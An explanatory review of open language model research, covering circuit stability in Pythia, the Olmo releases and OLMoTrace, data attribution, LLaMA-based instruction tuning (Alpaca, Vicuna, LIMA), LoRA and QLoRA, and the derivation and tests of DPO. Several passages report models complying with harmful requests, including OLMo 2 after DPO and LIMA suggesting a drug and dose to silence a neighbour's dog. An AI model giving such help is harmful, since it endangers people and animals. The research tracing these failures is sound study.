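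Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160M model, head 4.6 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, when other heads took over. Head 5.9 raised the score of the next item in a series (such as "Friday" after "Thursday") but lost this function late in training, just as head 11.0 strengthened. Performance stayed level throughout. Tigges and colleagues suspect self-repair of the kind Wang and colleagues saw in GPT-2 small, but did not investigate the mechanism.

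The procedure for completing names was more stable than the heads that carried it out. It had the same main stages as in GPT-2 small. At each stage, Tigges and colleagues compared the effect of removing the expected heads with the effect of removing everything that feeds into that stage. The first effect was generally more than 50% of the second, and more than 70% for the heads that directly affect the answer. These shares did not shift abruptly when individual heads changed roles, and they were also high in the larger models.

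Some details differed. The 160M model used no Duplicate Token Heads. In GPT-2 small, the Negative Name Movers lower the score of the correct name. Their counterparts in Pythia mainly lowered the score of the wrong name, which helped the model choose the correct one. Larger models generally had larger circuits. The circuit for a pronoun task still changed considerably late in training.

These results give some reason to expect the roles found in one model to recur in others, but little reason to expect the same numbered heads to fill them. The evidence is limited because Tigges and colleagues looked for a procedure they already knew from GPT-2, and with a share of 50%, the models may also reach the answer in other ways. They studied one family of models and caution that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more possible solutions.

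### What Olmo adds

EleutherAI's release covers only pretraining. Other researchers have tuned the models further, and the first tests of DPO used Pythia-2.8B, but researchers cannot use Pythia's records to study what a developer's instruction tuning or preference tuning does. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, also publishes these later stages for its Olmo models.

*OLMo* (2024) describes the first Olmo release, which included the training data, the training and evaluation code, and measurements from the training runs. The release also included versions of the model after instruction tuning and after DPO, with the data for both. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes its successor, which comes in sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, about twenty times as many as Pythia.

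*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) extends the release to the full "model flow", which includes every stage, checkpoint, data point and piece of software behind the models. Besides the base models, there are Instruct models for ordinary requests, Think models that reason at length before answering, and RL Zero models trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. Researchers can compare a model before and after a given stage and inspect the data used in that stage. Olmo 3 comes in only two sizes, 7B and 32B, so Pythia remains the better choice for studying the effect of scale.

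### OLMoTrace and the limits of text matching

Access to trillions of tokens is of little use without a way to search them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, presented a tool that links passages in an Olmo model's output to the training text. It works in three steps:

1. Before any search, the developers build a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. A program can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. About forty halvings are enough for a trillion positions.
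2. For a given output, the program finds the longest passages that occur word for word in the training text.
3. It retrieves documents that contain these passages and ranks them with BM25, a standard measure of how well a document's words match a query.

A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from that document, but the model might have written the same thing without it, because the same phrase may occur in thousands of other documents. The lack of a match is also weak evidence that a document had no influence, since a model can learn a fact from one wording and express it in another.

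*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) gives an example of such a miss. It tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions, where each new name interrupted the verbatim match. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a new name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points below another method on a measure of how highly each method ranked the true source.

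Researchers can also learn little about a model's judgements from exact matches. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the same kind of matching to moral decisions by OLMo-2-32B and found little verbatim overlap. Of the matching words, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The 1% alone means little, because a decision is probably much shorter than the reasoning before it. Still, a researcher could hardly use these matches to explain why the model made its decisions.

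Influence functions estimate how much a single training document changed a particular answer, which brings researchers closer to establishing cause. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty, who use influence functions to find which kinds of text contribute to Olmo's ability to interpret people's beliefs and intentions. These are still estimates, and the direct test is to change the data and train the model again, as Biderman and colleagues did with pronouns.

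### From a behaviour back to the preference data

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, carried out this test on OLMo 2 7B. They found that after DPO the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction about form, such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 prompts of this kind, it gave harmful responses a little over 7% of the time. Before DPO, the model almost never did, with or without the added instruction.

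To find the cause, they represented the behaviour and the training data as directions in the activations of the model from before DPO. For the behaviour, they subtracted the average activations for a refusal from those for a compliant response, then averaged the differences over 150 prompts. For each of the 378,341 preference pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one. They then ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched that of the behaviour.

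In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected answer refused. These pairs got into the data unintentionally. Ai2 had generated answers with 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them, and the grading evidently sometimes favored compliance. Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the DPO training. The rate of harmful responses fell by 63%, to 2.9%. When they instead swapped the accepted and rejected labels, the rate fell by 78%, to 1.7%, with a small loss in mathematics performance. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web version of the study published by the interpretability company Goodfire, adds that removing all data from the four worst of the 20 models reduced the rate by 84%.

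Retraining provides much stronger evidence than a ranking or a text match. It shows that the 30,000 pairs contribute to the behaviour as a group, but not how much any single pair matters. Some harmful responses remained after every change.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), most of them at Goodfire, tried to predict the effects of preference data before training. They studied Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 used to tune Olmo 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If a group of features was more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, they predicted that DPO would make those features more common.

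They then ran the training on Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's open-weight models. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). For changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the result does not show how well the predictions hold for other prompts.

The method picked out pairs that teach models to comply with unsafe requests, often in a fictional setting. After DPO, both Llama and Olmo models complied with harmful requests more often and refused harmless ones less often, so the data seem to encourage compliance in general. Another group of pairs favoured fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Ai2 (2026) says the resulting change occurred in Olmo, but Bhalla and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B after tuning that model on Dolci.

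These effects were harder to correct than to find. Adding a term for refusal to the training objective reliably restored refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of the gain in other skills. But even after Bhalla and colleagues removed the preference pairs matching the fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They found a larger group of similar examples in the earlier instruction-tuning data, and suspect that other preference pairs amplified what the model had already learned there. Of four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, they achieved a statistically significant reduction in only one, the invention of web links on sensitive topics.

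Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results, since its *Predictive Data Debugging* also advertises a product built on the method. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a study of instruction tuning on Olmo 3 7B, reports a less favourable result. It used a less compute-intensive form of training on 1% of the data and found that many behaviours reappeared even when the model trained only on a narrow slice, such as coding examples. It attributes this to the training shifting the model into an assistant-like mode that brings these behaviours with it, so no small set of examples is responsible. Refusal was the main exception. Xiao and Aranguri's successful case also concerned refusal, so refusal may be unusually easy to trace.

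### The price of a known history

Fully open models have usually trailed the best open-weight models, so researchers who want a known training history have had to accept a weaker model. The gap has narrowed at times. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* calls its models competitive with Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 at similar sizes, though this is the developers' own assessment. In December 2025, Ettinger and colleagues claimed only that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B was the strongest fully open thinking model to date, a claim that doesn't cover models whose developers keep the training data private.

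Fully open models probably still trail in late 2026, but claims from 2025 are too old to confirm it. There are also few fully open models to choose from. Most open-weight models come without their full training data and checkpoints, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out when Olmo 3 appeared. Xiao and Aranguri used OLMo 2 because they knew of no other recent, competitive family that released what they needed for retraining.

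Pythia's weaker performance matters more for some questions than for others. A researcher who wants to know when Name Movers appear loses little by using Pythia, since even its 160M model can complete the names. But researchers can't use Pythia's records to study behaviours that occur only in much stronger models.

Meta had not released Llama's pretraining data, but Bhalla and colleagues could still study tuning by combining Meta's model with Ai2's public data, which let them observe everything that happened after pretraining. This approach does not work for studying abilities that arise during pretraining.

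## LLaMA and Alpaca: instruction tuning outside the large laboratories

Tuning a company's base model on separately collected data became common in the spring of 2023, after Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Within weeks, university groups were turning LLaMA into chatbots for a few hundred dollars each, and some reported that their chatbots performed nearly as well as ChatGPT.

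### The release and the leak

In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained fairly small models on much more text than was usual. Earlier research on how best to use a fixed training budget had recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model. Meta's team used 1 trillion tokens for the 7B and 13B models and 1.4 trillion for the two larger ones. The extra training is a one-time expense, after which a small model is cheaper to run than a large one. LLaMA-13B outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics card.

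Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a non-commercial licence. In early March 2023, as CyberScoop reported, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta sent takedown requests, but LLaMA was by then an open-weight model in practice, with a licence that still barred commercial use.

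Instruction tuning itself was not new. Touvron and colleagues tried it briefly on LLaMA-65B with an existing procedure, which raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 63.4% to 68.9%. Outside groups had mostly lacked a strong base model to apply it to. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, measured how much the base model matters by training four models of about 7 billion parameters on the same instruction data:

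| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Average score after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 22.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 26.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 38.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.7 |

The average covers six tests: knowledge, mathematics, general reasoning, multilingual question answering, coding and open-ended requests. Tuned the same way, the best base model scored twice as high as the worst. Scores rise with the amount of pretraining text, though the models also differ in the quality of that text and in architecture.

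### Alpaca's 52,000 examples

Alpaca, from a group at Stanford, became the best-known early model built on LLaMA. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, describe a recipe with three steps:

1. They took 175 tasks that people had written for an earlier project, *Self-Instruct* (2022). Each has an instruction and a good answer, and 25 of them are classification tasks.
2. They showed examples from this set to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and had it write new instructions and answers in the same style. This produced 52,000 different instructions and cost less than $500.
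3. They trained LLaMA 7B on the resulting pairs. The run took three hours on eight A100 processors and cost less than $100.

The third step used 24 processor-hours. Meta had spent 82,432 on pretraining the same model, about 3,400 times as many.

Some tasks include a separate input. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025), which presents a later method of the same kind, gives an example with the instruction "Describe a situation in which the given stereotype can harm you" and the input "All Asians are smart!" The answer begins "Imagine you're a small child of Asian descent" and describes a child who has heard this stereotype all her life but struggles at school.

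During training, the model receives the instruction, the input and the answer as one text. The difference from pretraining is that only the answer counts towards the loss:

L = −Σ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁), summed over the tokens tⱼ of the answer

If the model gives "Imagine" a probability of 0.5 after the instruction and input, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it would add 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss, which makes answers like those in the data more probable. The model doesn't learn to write the instructions, because the loss excludes their tokens.

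In a blind test, the five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 on instructions that covered everyday uses such as writing emails and social media posts. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. With 179 comparisons, chance could move Alpaca's share by about 7 percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with a modest advantage for either model.

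Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their test was limited in scale and diversity. They also noticed that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, when they asked for the capital of Tanzania, Alpaca named Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced as the capital in 1974.

### Shared conversations and hand-picked answers

Alpaca's answers were short, like those of its teacher. LMSYS, a team from several universities, instead trained *Vicuna* (2023) on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. These contained real requests, longer answers and follow-up questions. Training LLaMA 13B on them cost about $300.

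The team wrote 80 questions with GPT-4's help and had GPT-4 score each answer in a pair out of 10. Vicuna got 638 points and ChatGPT 693. From these totals, the team claimed in the title of its announcement that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but in a footnote it called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

The percentage is hard to interpret because dividing one model's point total by another's doesn't measure what share of the other's ability it has. GPT-4 gave Vicuna totals from 638 to 704, depending on which model's answers it was comparing with Vicuna's, and still gave the untuned LLaMA-13B 513 points.

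Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, used far less data and no answers from another company's chatbot. The team, most of whom worked at Meta, trained LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples. They took 400 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories and other pieces from a Reddit writing forum, and 50 tasks from an existing research collection, and wrote the remaining 200 examples themselves. In the wikiHow examples, the instruction is the article's title, such as "How to cook an omelette?", and the answer is its body. To keep the style of the answers consistent while the questions varied widely, they removed forum answers that were very short or written in the first person.

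Crowd workers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Claude and 43% with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a 65B model trained on Alpaca's data, which has 52 times as many examples as LIMA's.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning only teaches it which style and format to use with users. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their experiments with LLaMA 7B fit this view. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade of the model's responses by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to 16 times as many examples did not raise it. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data reduced its dialogue failures from 15 in 42 turns to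 1 in 46.

The evidence is stronger for style than for the rest of the hypothesis. Crowd workers chose the answers they preferred, and ChatGPT graded the experiments on filtering and quantity, but neither method directly tests whether tuning can add knowledge or skill. LIMA was also less reliable than a commercial product. It responded safely to only six of ten requests with malicious intent. When a user wanted to put something in a neighbour's dog's food to quiet it at night, the model suggested a drug and a dose.

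### Training a small part of the model

Most university groups could not train a model as large as LIMA, which has 65 billion parameters, even on only 1,000 examples. To train every weight, the computer must hold in memory the weights, a gradient for each and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, had introduced a way to avoid most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them.

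Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. With LoRA, the output becomes

y = Wx + BAx

where A and B are two narrow matrices. In LLaMA 7B, the vector at each position has 4,096 numbers, so a square matrix that turns one such vector into another has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. If the researcher chooses a rank of 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the number in W. The product BA has the same shape as W, but it can change the output along only eight directions.

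A usually starts with small random values and B with zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before (*BaLoRA*, 2026). Adding BA to W after training lets the tuned model run as fast as the original. *LoRA* reports that on GPT-3, the method reduced the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three, with no loss of quality on the models it tested.

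The frozen weights still take up memory. LLaMA-65B needs about 130 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight. *QLoRA* (2023) stores each weight in 4 bits, which takes about 33 GB and leaves room on a single 48 GB graphics card for the LoRA matrices and the rest of the computation. Gradients pass through the frozen weights but change only A and B. According to *QLoRA*, this method performs as well as 16-bit tuning, and its team used it to train more than 1,000 models. A survey, *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), calls it a standard technique among LLaMA's users.

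*QLoRA* also made the strongest claim of near-parity with ChatGPT. It reported that its best model, Guanaco, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna benchmark after 24 hours of training on one graphics card.

### What the near-parity scores measured

If a day of training on one GPU could nearly reproduce ChatGPT, OpenAI's advantage would not last long. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at Berkeley. They trained GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT and other public sources. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which.

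The first results looked as good as Vicuna's. The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But these ratings soon stopped improving as the training data grew. On tests with known answers, the tuned models did no better than the untuned model in factual knowledge, coding or the subjects in MMLU.

The difference is clearest on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. For comparison, Gudibande and colleagues trained models on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of this test. They gave ChatGPT ten real examples to work from, including "name of the bird in the lion king", with the answer "Zazu".

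| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Pairs in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad conversations made the models worse, while training on the narrow set brought the 13B model most of the way to ChatGPT's score. Format may explain part of both changes, because the test counts only exact matches and a model trained on long, chatty answers may give the bird's name within a longer sentence. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that this kind of mismatch led to the lower scores.

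The workers' ratings and the test scores differ because style is much easier to copy, and to judge, than accuracy. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, untuned LLaMA's answer also did 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another, the tuned model wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject and is paid to compare many answers may easily miss such errors. GPT-4 showed the same pattern when used as a judge.

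Gudibande and colleagues conclude that better base models would improve open models more than additional imitation data would. Like Zhou and colleagues, they think that tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Their experiments cover supervised training on about a thousandth as much text as pretraining, and they acknowledge that the results don't rule out greater transfer from much larger or better-chosen datasets. In 2023, however, they doubted that collecting such data would be worthwhile.

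### One model, twelve datasets

Alpaca, Vicuna and LIMA differ in data, model size, training details and evaluation, so their published results don't show which data worked best. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Ai2, trained LLaMA 13B on each of twelve public instruction datasets and ran the same tests on every version. They also tried two mixtures. The first contained answers and reasoning written by people, and the second added three datasets with answers from OpenAI's models. They named the models trained on the second mixture Tülu.

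| Training data | Examples | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | |
| Human-written reasoning steps | 100,000 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Open Assistant (volunteers' dialogues) | 34,795 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| Alpaca, answers by GPT-4 | 52,002 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
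| ShareGPT | 168,864 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Human mixture | | 50.2 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Human and GPT mixture | | 49.3 | 40.5 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

The last column shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of text-davinci-003. No dataset was best at everything. Worked reasoning steps helped most with mathematics but hardly at all with open-ended requests, for which ShareGPT was best. The second mixture had the highest average, although it was rarely the best on any individual test.

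The model trained on Alpaca's data won only 21.9% of the comparisons in the last column, while Stanford's students had found the original Alpaca about equal to the same OpenAI model. The two evaluations used different judges and mostly different prompts, and GPT-4, the judge here, seems to rate longer answers higher. Across the datasets, win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in a model's answers. Replacing text-davinci-003's answers to Alpaca's instructions with GPT-4's made the answers two and a half times as long and tripled the win rate, but raised the knowledge score by only 2 points.

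These results partly disagree with the Berkeley study, since training on ShareGPT raised test scores. Some of the gain in knowledge probably reflects the prompt format, because Wang and colleagues asked the MMLU questions without examples, while Touvron and colleagues had measured 46.9% for untuned LLaMA 13B with five examples in the prompt. Format is a less likely explanation for the gain in mathematics, because those prompts already included eight worked examples. Wang and colleagues infer that imitation can improve abilities if the data cover enough skills.

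In these studies, instruction tuning did not close the gap with ChatGPT. Tülu 65B averaged 56.7 on the six tests, while ChatGPT averaged 72.3. On coding, Tülu 65B scored 49.4 and ChatGPT scored 88.4.

### Closed teachers in open research

Taori and colleagues allowed only academic use of Alpaca, partly because of LLaMA's licence and partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models. The tuning data therefore came with a restriction from a closed laboratory, even though anyone could download it.

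Whether such research counts as open depends on the research question. Alpaca's 52,000 pairs are public, so anyone can train a different base model on them, or delete some and repeat the training, without OpenAI's cooperation. But outsiders can't find out why text-davinci-003 wrote a particular answer, and a student model may copy its teacher's errors and biases. Gudibande and colleagues warn that a hidden model in the training process makes some scientific questions difficult to answer. Once a company retires a teacher model, nobody can generate more data from it. Vicuna was less open than Alpaca in that LMSYS released its weights but not the conversations used to train it, so Wang and colleagues had to use somebody else's reconstruction of them.

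Their two mixtures give a rough idea of what the closed teachers contributed. Adding the data from OpenAI's models raised the average from 39.2 to 45.2, but almost all of the gain came from coding and from the open-ended requests that GPT-4 judged. On the other four tests, the average rose only from 43.8 to 44.7. LIMA was trained on answers written by people and did well in its comparisons, but Zhou and colleagues say that such examples take great effort to produce and are hard to scale up.

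Some newer projects use open-weight models to generate training data. *REFINE-AF* (2025) starts from the same 175 tasks as Alpaca but generates its instructions with Llama 2 or Mistral 7B. Generating 15,000 instructions took about 20 days on a single A100 GPU. *SeDi-Instruct* produced one dataset with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another with ChatGPT, and tuned the same base model on each.

Ai2's later data are also public, but they still depend partly on closed models. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) released all the data, code and checkpoints for Tülu 2 with *Camels in a Changing Climate*. For OLMo 2, Ai2 used GPT-4o to grade the answers in its preference data. If the teacher model has open weights, other researchers can keep the exact model and generate the data again. They still can't trace everything the teacher passes on if its own tuning data are unpublished, as with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

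## Direct preference optimisation: the method and its tests on small open models

Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one for instruction tuning. RLHF learns from such choices, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe it as complex and often unstable in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their alternative, DPO, trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, with a loss that takes only a few lines of code. They tested it on three open-weight models, the largest with 6 billion parameters.

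### What RLHF optimises

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF. Write π(y | x) for the probability that a language model gives to answer y after prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward, a number that measures how good the answer is. Nobody can observe the reward, only the choices people make, so RLHF needs an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

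P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, people choose the first 73% of the time. The same is true for rewards of 102 and 101, because only the difference counts, and DPO depends on this property.

This assumption is strong because it gives each answer a single reward for everybody. If 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a long one, the formula treats them as a single person who chooses the short answer 60% of the time. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that training under this assumption can favour the majority and neglect minority views.

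To train the reward model, a developer collects prompts x, each with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, and minimises −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). This loss is small when the better answer has a clearly higher reward. The developer then tunes the language model π to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average covers prompts from the data and answers that the model itself writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ACDC also uses to compare predictions. Here it measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference model π₀. A larger β keeps the two closer together. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards odd text on which the reward model is unreliable, or settle on a single high-scoring answer.

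Because an answer consists of discrete word choices, the developer can't simply differentiate this average with respect to the weights. Most developers used PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts the weights in small steps. PPO requires four networks: the language model, the reference model, the reward model and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect.

### From the objective to the loss

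Rafailov and colleagues avoid the reinforcement learning by first working out which model would maximise the objective. For one prompt, the objective is the average, over the model's answers, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Now define a new model, πᵣ, by taking the reference model and multiplying the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

πᵣ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

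Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for r and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ πᵣ)

The first term does not depend on π, so tuning can't change it. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical. The best possible model is therefore πᵣ.

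Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 0.2 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 0.1. The factors are exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(0) = 1, and Z is 4.19. The best model then gives the answers probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. With β at 1, the penalty would matter more, and the probabilities would be 0.55 and 0.45.

Researchers knew this formula before DPO but could hardly use it for language models, because Z(x) runs over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ answers of 20 tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues instead turned the formula around to express the reward in terms of the best model:

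r(x, y) = β log [πᵣ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

In the example, the first term is 0.057 for one answer and −0.143 for the other. The second term is 0.143 for both, and adding the two terms recovers the rewards of 0.2 and 0.

Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. What remains is a formula for people's preferences that contains two language models and no separate reward. Replacing the unknown best model with the model in training, π, and applying the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

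L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, which measures how much more probable an answer is under the tuned model than under the reference model. Training raises the implicit reward of the better answer relative to that of the worse one.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function is equivalent to exactly one of the form β log (π / π₀), as long as the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because they then lead to the same preferences and the same best model. But the proof is about the optimum, and it doesn't guarantee that DPO and PPO reach the same model in practice. PPO keeps scoring new answers that the model writes during training, while DPO uses only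 the pairs in its data.

Other groups were looking for ways to avoid reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues describe SLiC-HF, which penalises the model until the better answer's log-probability exceeds the worse one's by a set margin, and RRHF, which ranks several answers but still needs a reward model to do so.

### One pair by hand

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which anyone with the weights can read off in a single run. Suppose two answers to a prompt have these values:

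| Answer | Reference model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | −20 | −18 | +2 |
| Worse | −18 | −19 | −1 |

With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin between them is 0.3. The implied probability that people prefer the better answer is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. At the start of training, the tuned model was identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards were 0, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693. The worse answer was about 7.4 times as probable as the better one under the reference model, but under the tuned model the better answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the worse one.

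The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the better answer had fallen from −20 to −21 and the worse one from −18 to −22, the margin would again be 0.3 and the loss 0.554. DPO can therefore lower the loss while making both answers less probable, which shifts some probability to answers that are not in the data.

The gradient shows how much the model learns from each pair. A training step moves the weights in the direction

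β × σ(r̂⁻ − r̂⁺) × [direction that raises log π(y⁺ | x) − direction that raises log π(y⁻ | x)]

where r̂⁺ and r̂⁻ are the implicit rewards of the better and worse answers. The factor σ(r̂⁻ − r̂⁺) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 at the start and 0.43 for the pair above. If the model had the order wrong by the same margin, the weight would be 0.57, and once the margin reaches 3 it is below 0.05. Training thus concentrates on pairs that the model still orders wrongly, and mostly leaves the others alone.

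The reference model enters the gradient only through this weight. A method that drops the weight keeps lowering the probability of the worse answer, however improbable it already is, and nothing keeps the model near its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues tried one such method, unlikelihood training, on summaries of Reddit posts. The resulting model wrote a word or two and then repeated "when" dozens of times.

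A researcher needs the preference pairs, the starting model and a frozen copy of it as the reference model. The theory assumes that the answers in the data come from the reference model. Public datasets often contain answers from some other model, so Rafailov and colleagues recommend first tuning the starting model on the preferred answers, which brings it closer to the data. Their default settings were a β of 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

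### Film reviews, summaries and dialogue

The most controlled of the three tests used GPT-2 large. The task was to continue an IMDb film review in a positive tone, given its first two to eight tokens. Rafailov and colleagues first tuned the model on ordinary reviews, then used it to generate four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. This gave six pairs of continuations per opening, or 150,000 in total. They used a sentiment classifier to label the more positive continuation in each pair.

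Because the classifier defined the true reward, the researchers could measure exactly how well each method solved the RLHF problem. They did 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and plotted the average reward against the distance from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every distance. It even outperformed a version of PPO that received its rewards directly from the classifier instead of from a learned reward model. Both methods pursue the same objective, so the difference must come from how well they optimise it. However, the task is very simple, and a classifier's scores are more consistent than human preferences.

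The summarisation test used a version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, that had already been tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. The preference data came from people who had compared summaries written by a similar model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones in about 61% of cases, and PPO's in 57%.

Both figures are for a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most probable next token. Higher temperatures make its choices more random. PPO's win rate dropped sharply as the temperature rose, at worst to the level of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Rafailov and colleagues had hardly adjusted β for this task, so more tuning might have improved DPO's results.

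The DPO and PPO models also summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference tuning. At a temperature of 0, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons and PPO's in 26%. This is some evidence that DPO's advantage wasn't limited to Reddit posts, though both models lost most of the comparisons.

The dialogue test used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 170,000 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Each ends with two replies, one of which a person preferred. No instruction-tuned version of Pythia was available for this task, so Rafailov and colleagues first trained the model on the preferred replies and then applied DPO. They used GPT-4 to compare each method's replies with the preferred replies in the test data. Among the methods that were practical to run, only DPO improved on the preferred replies.

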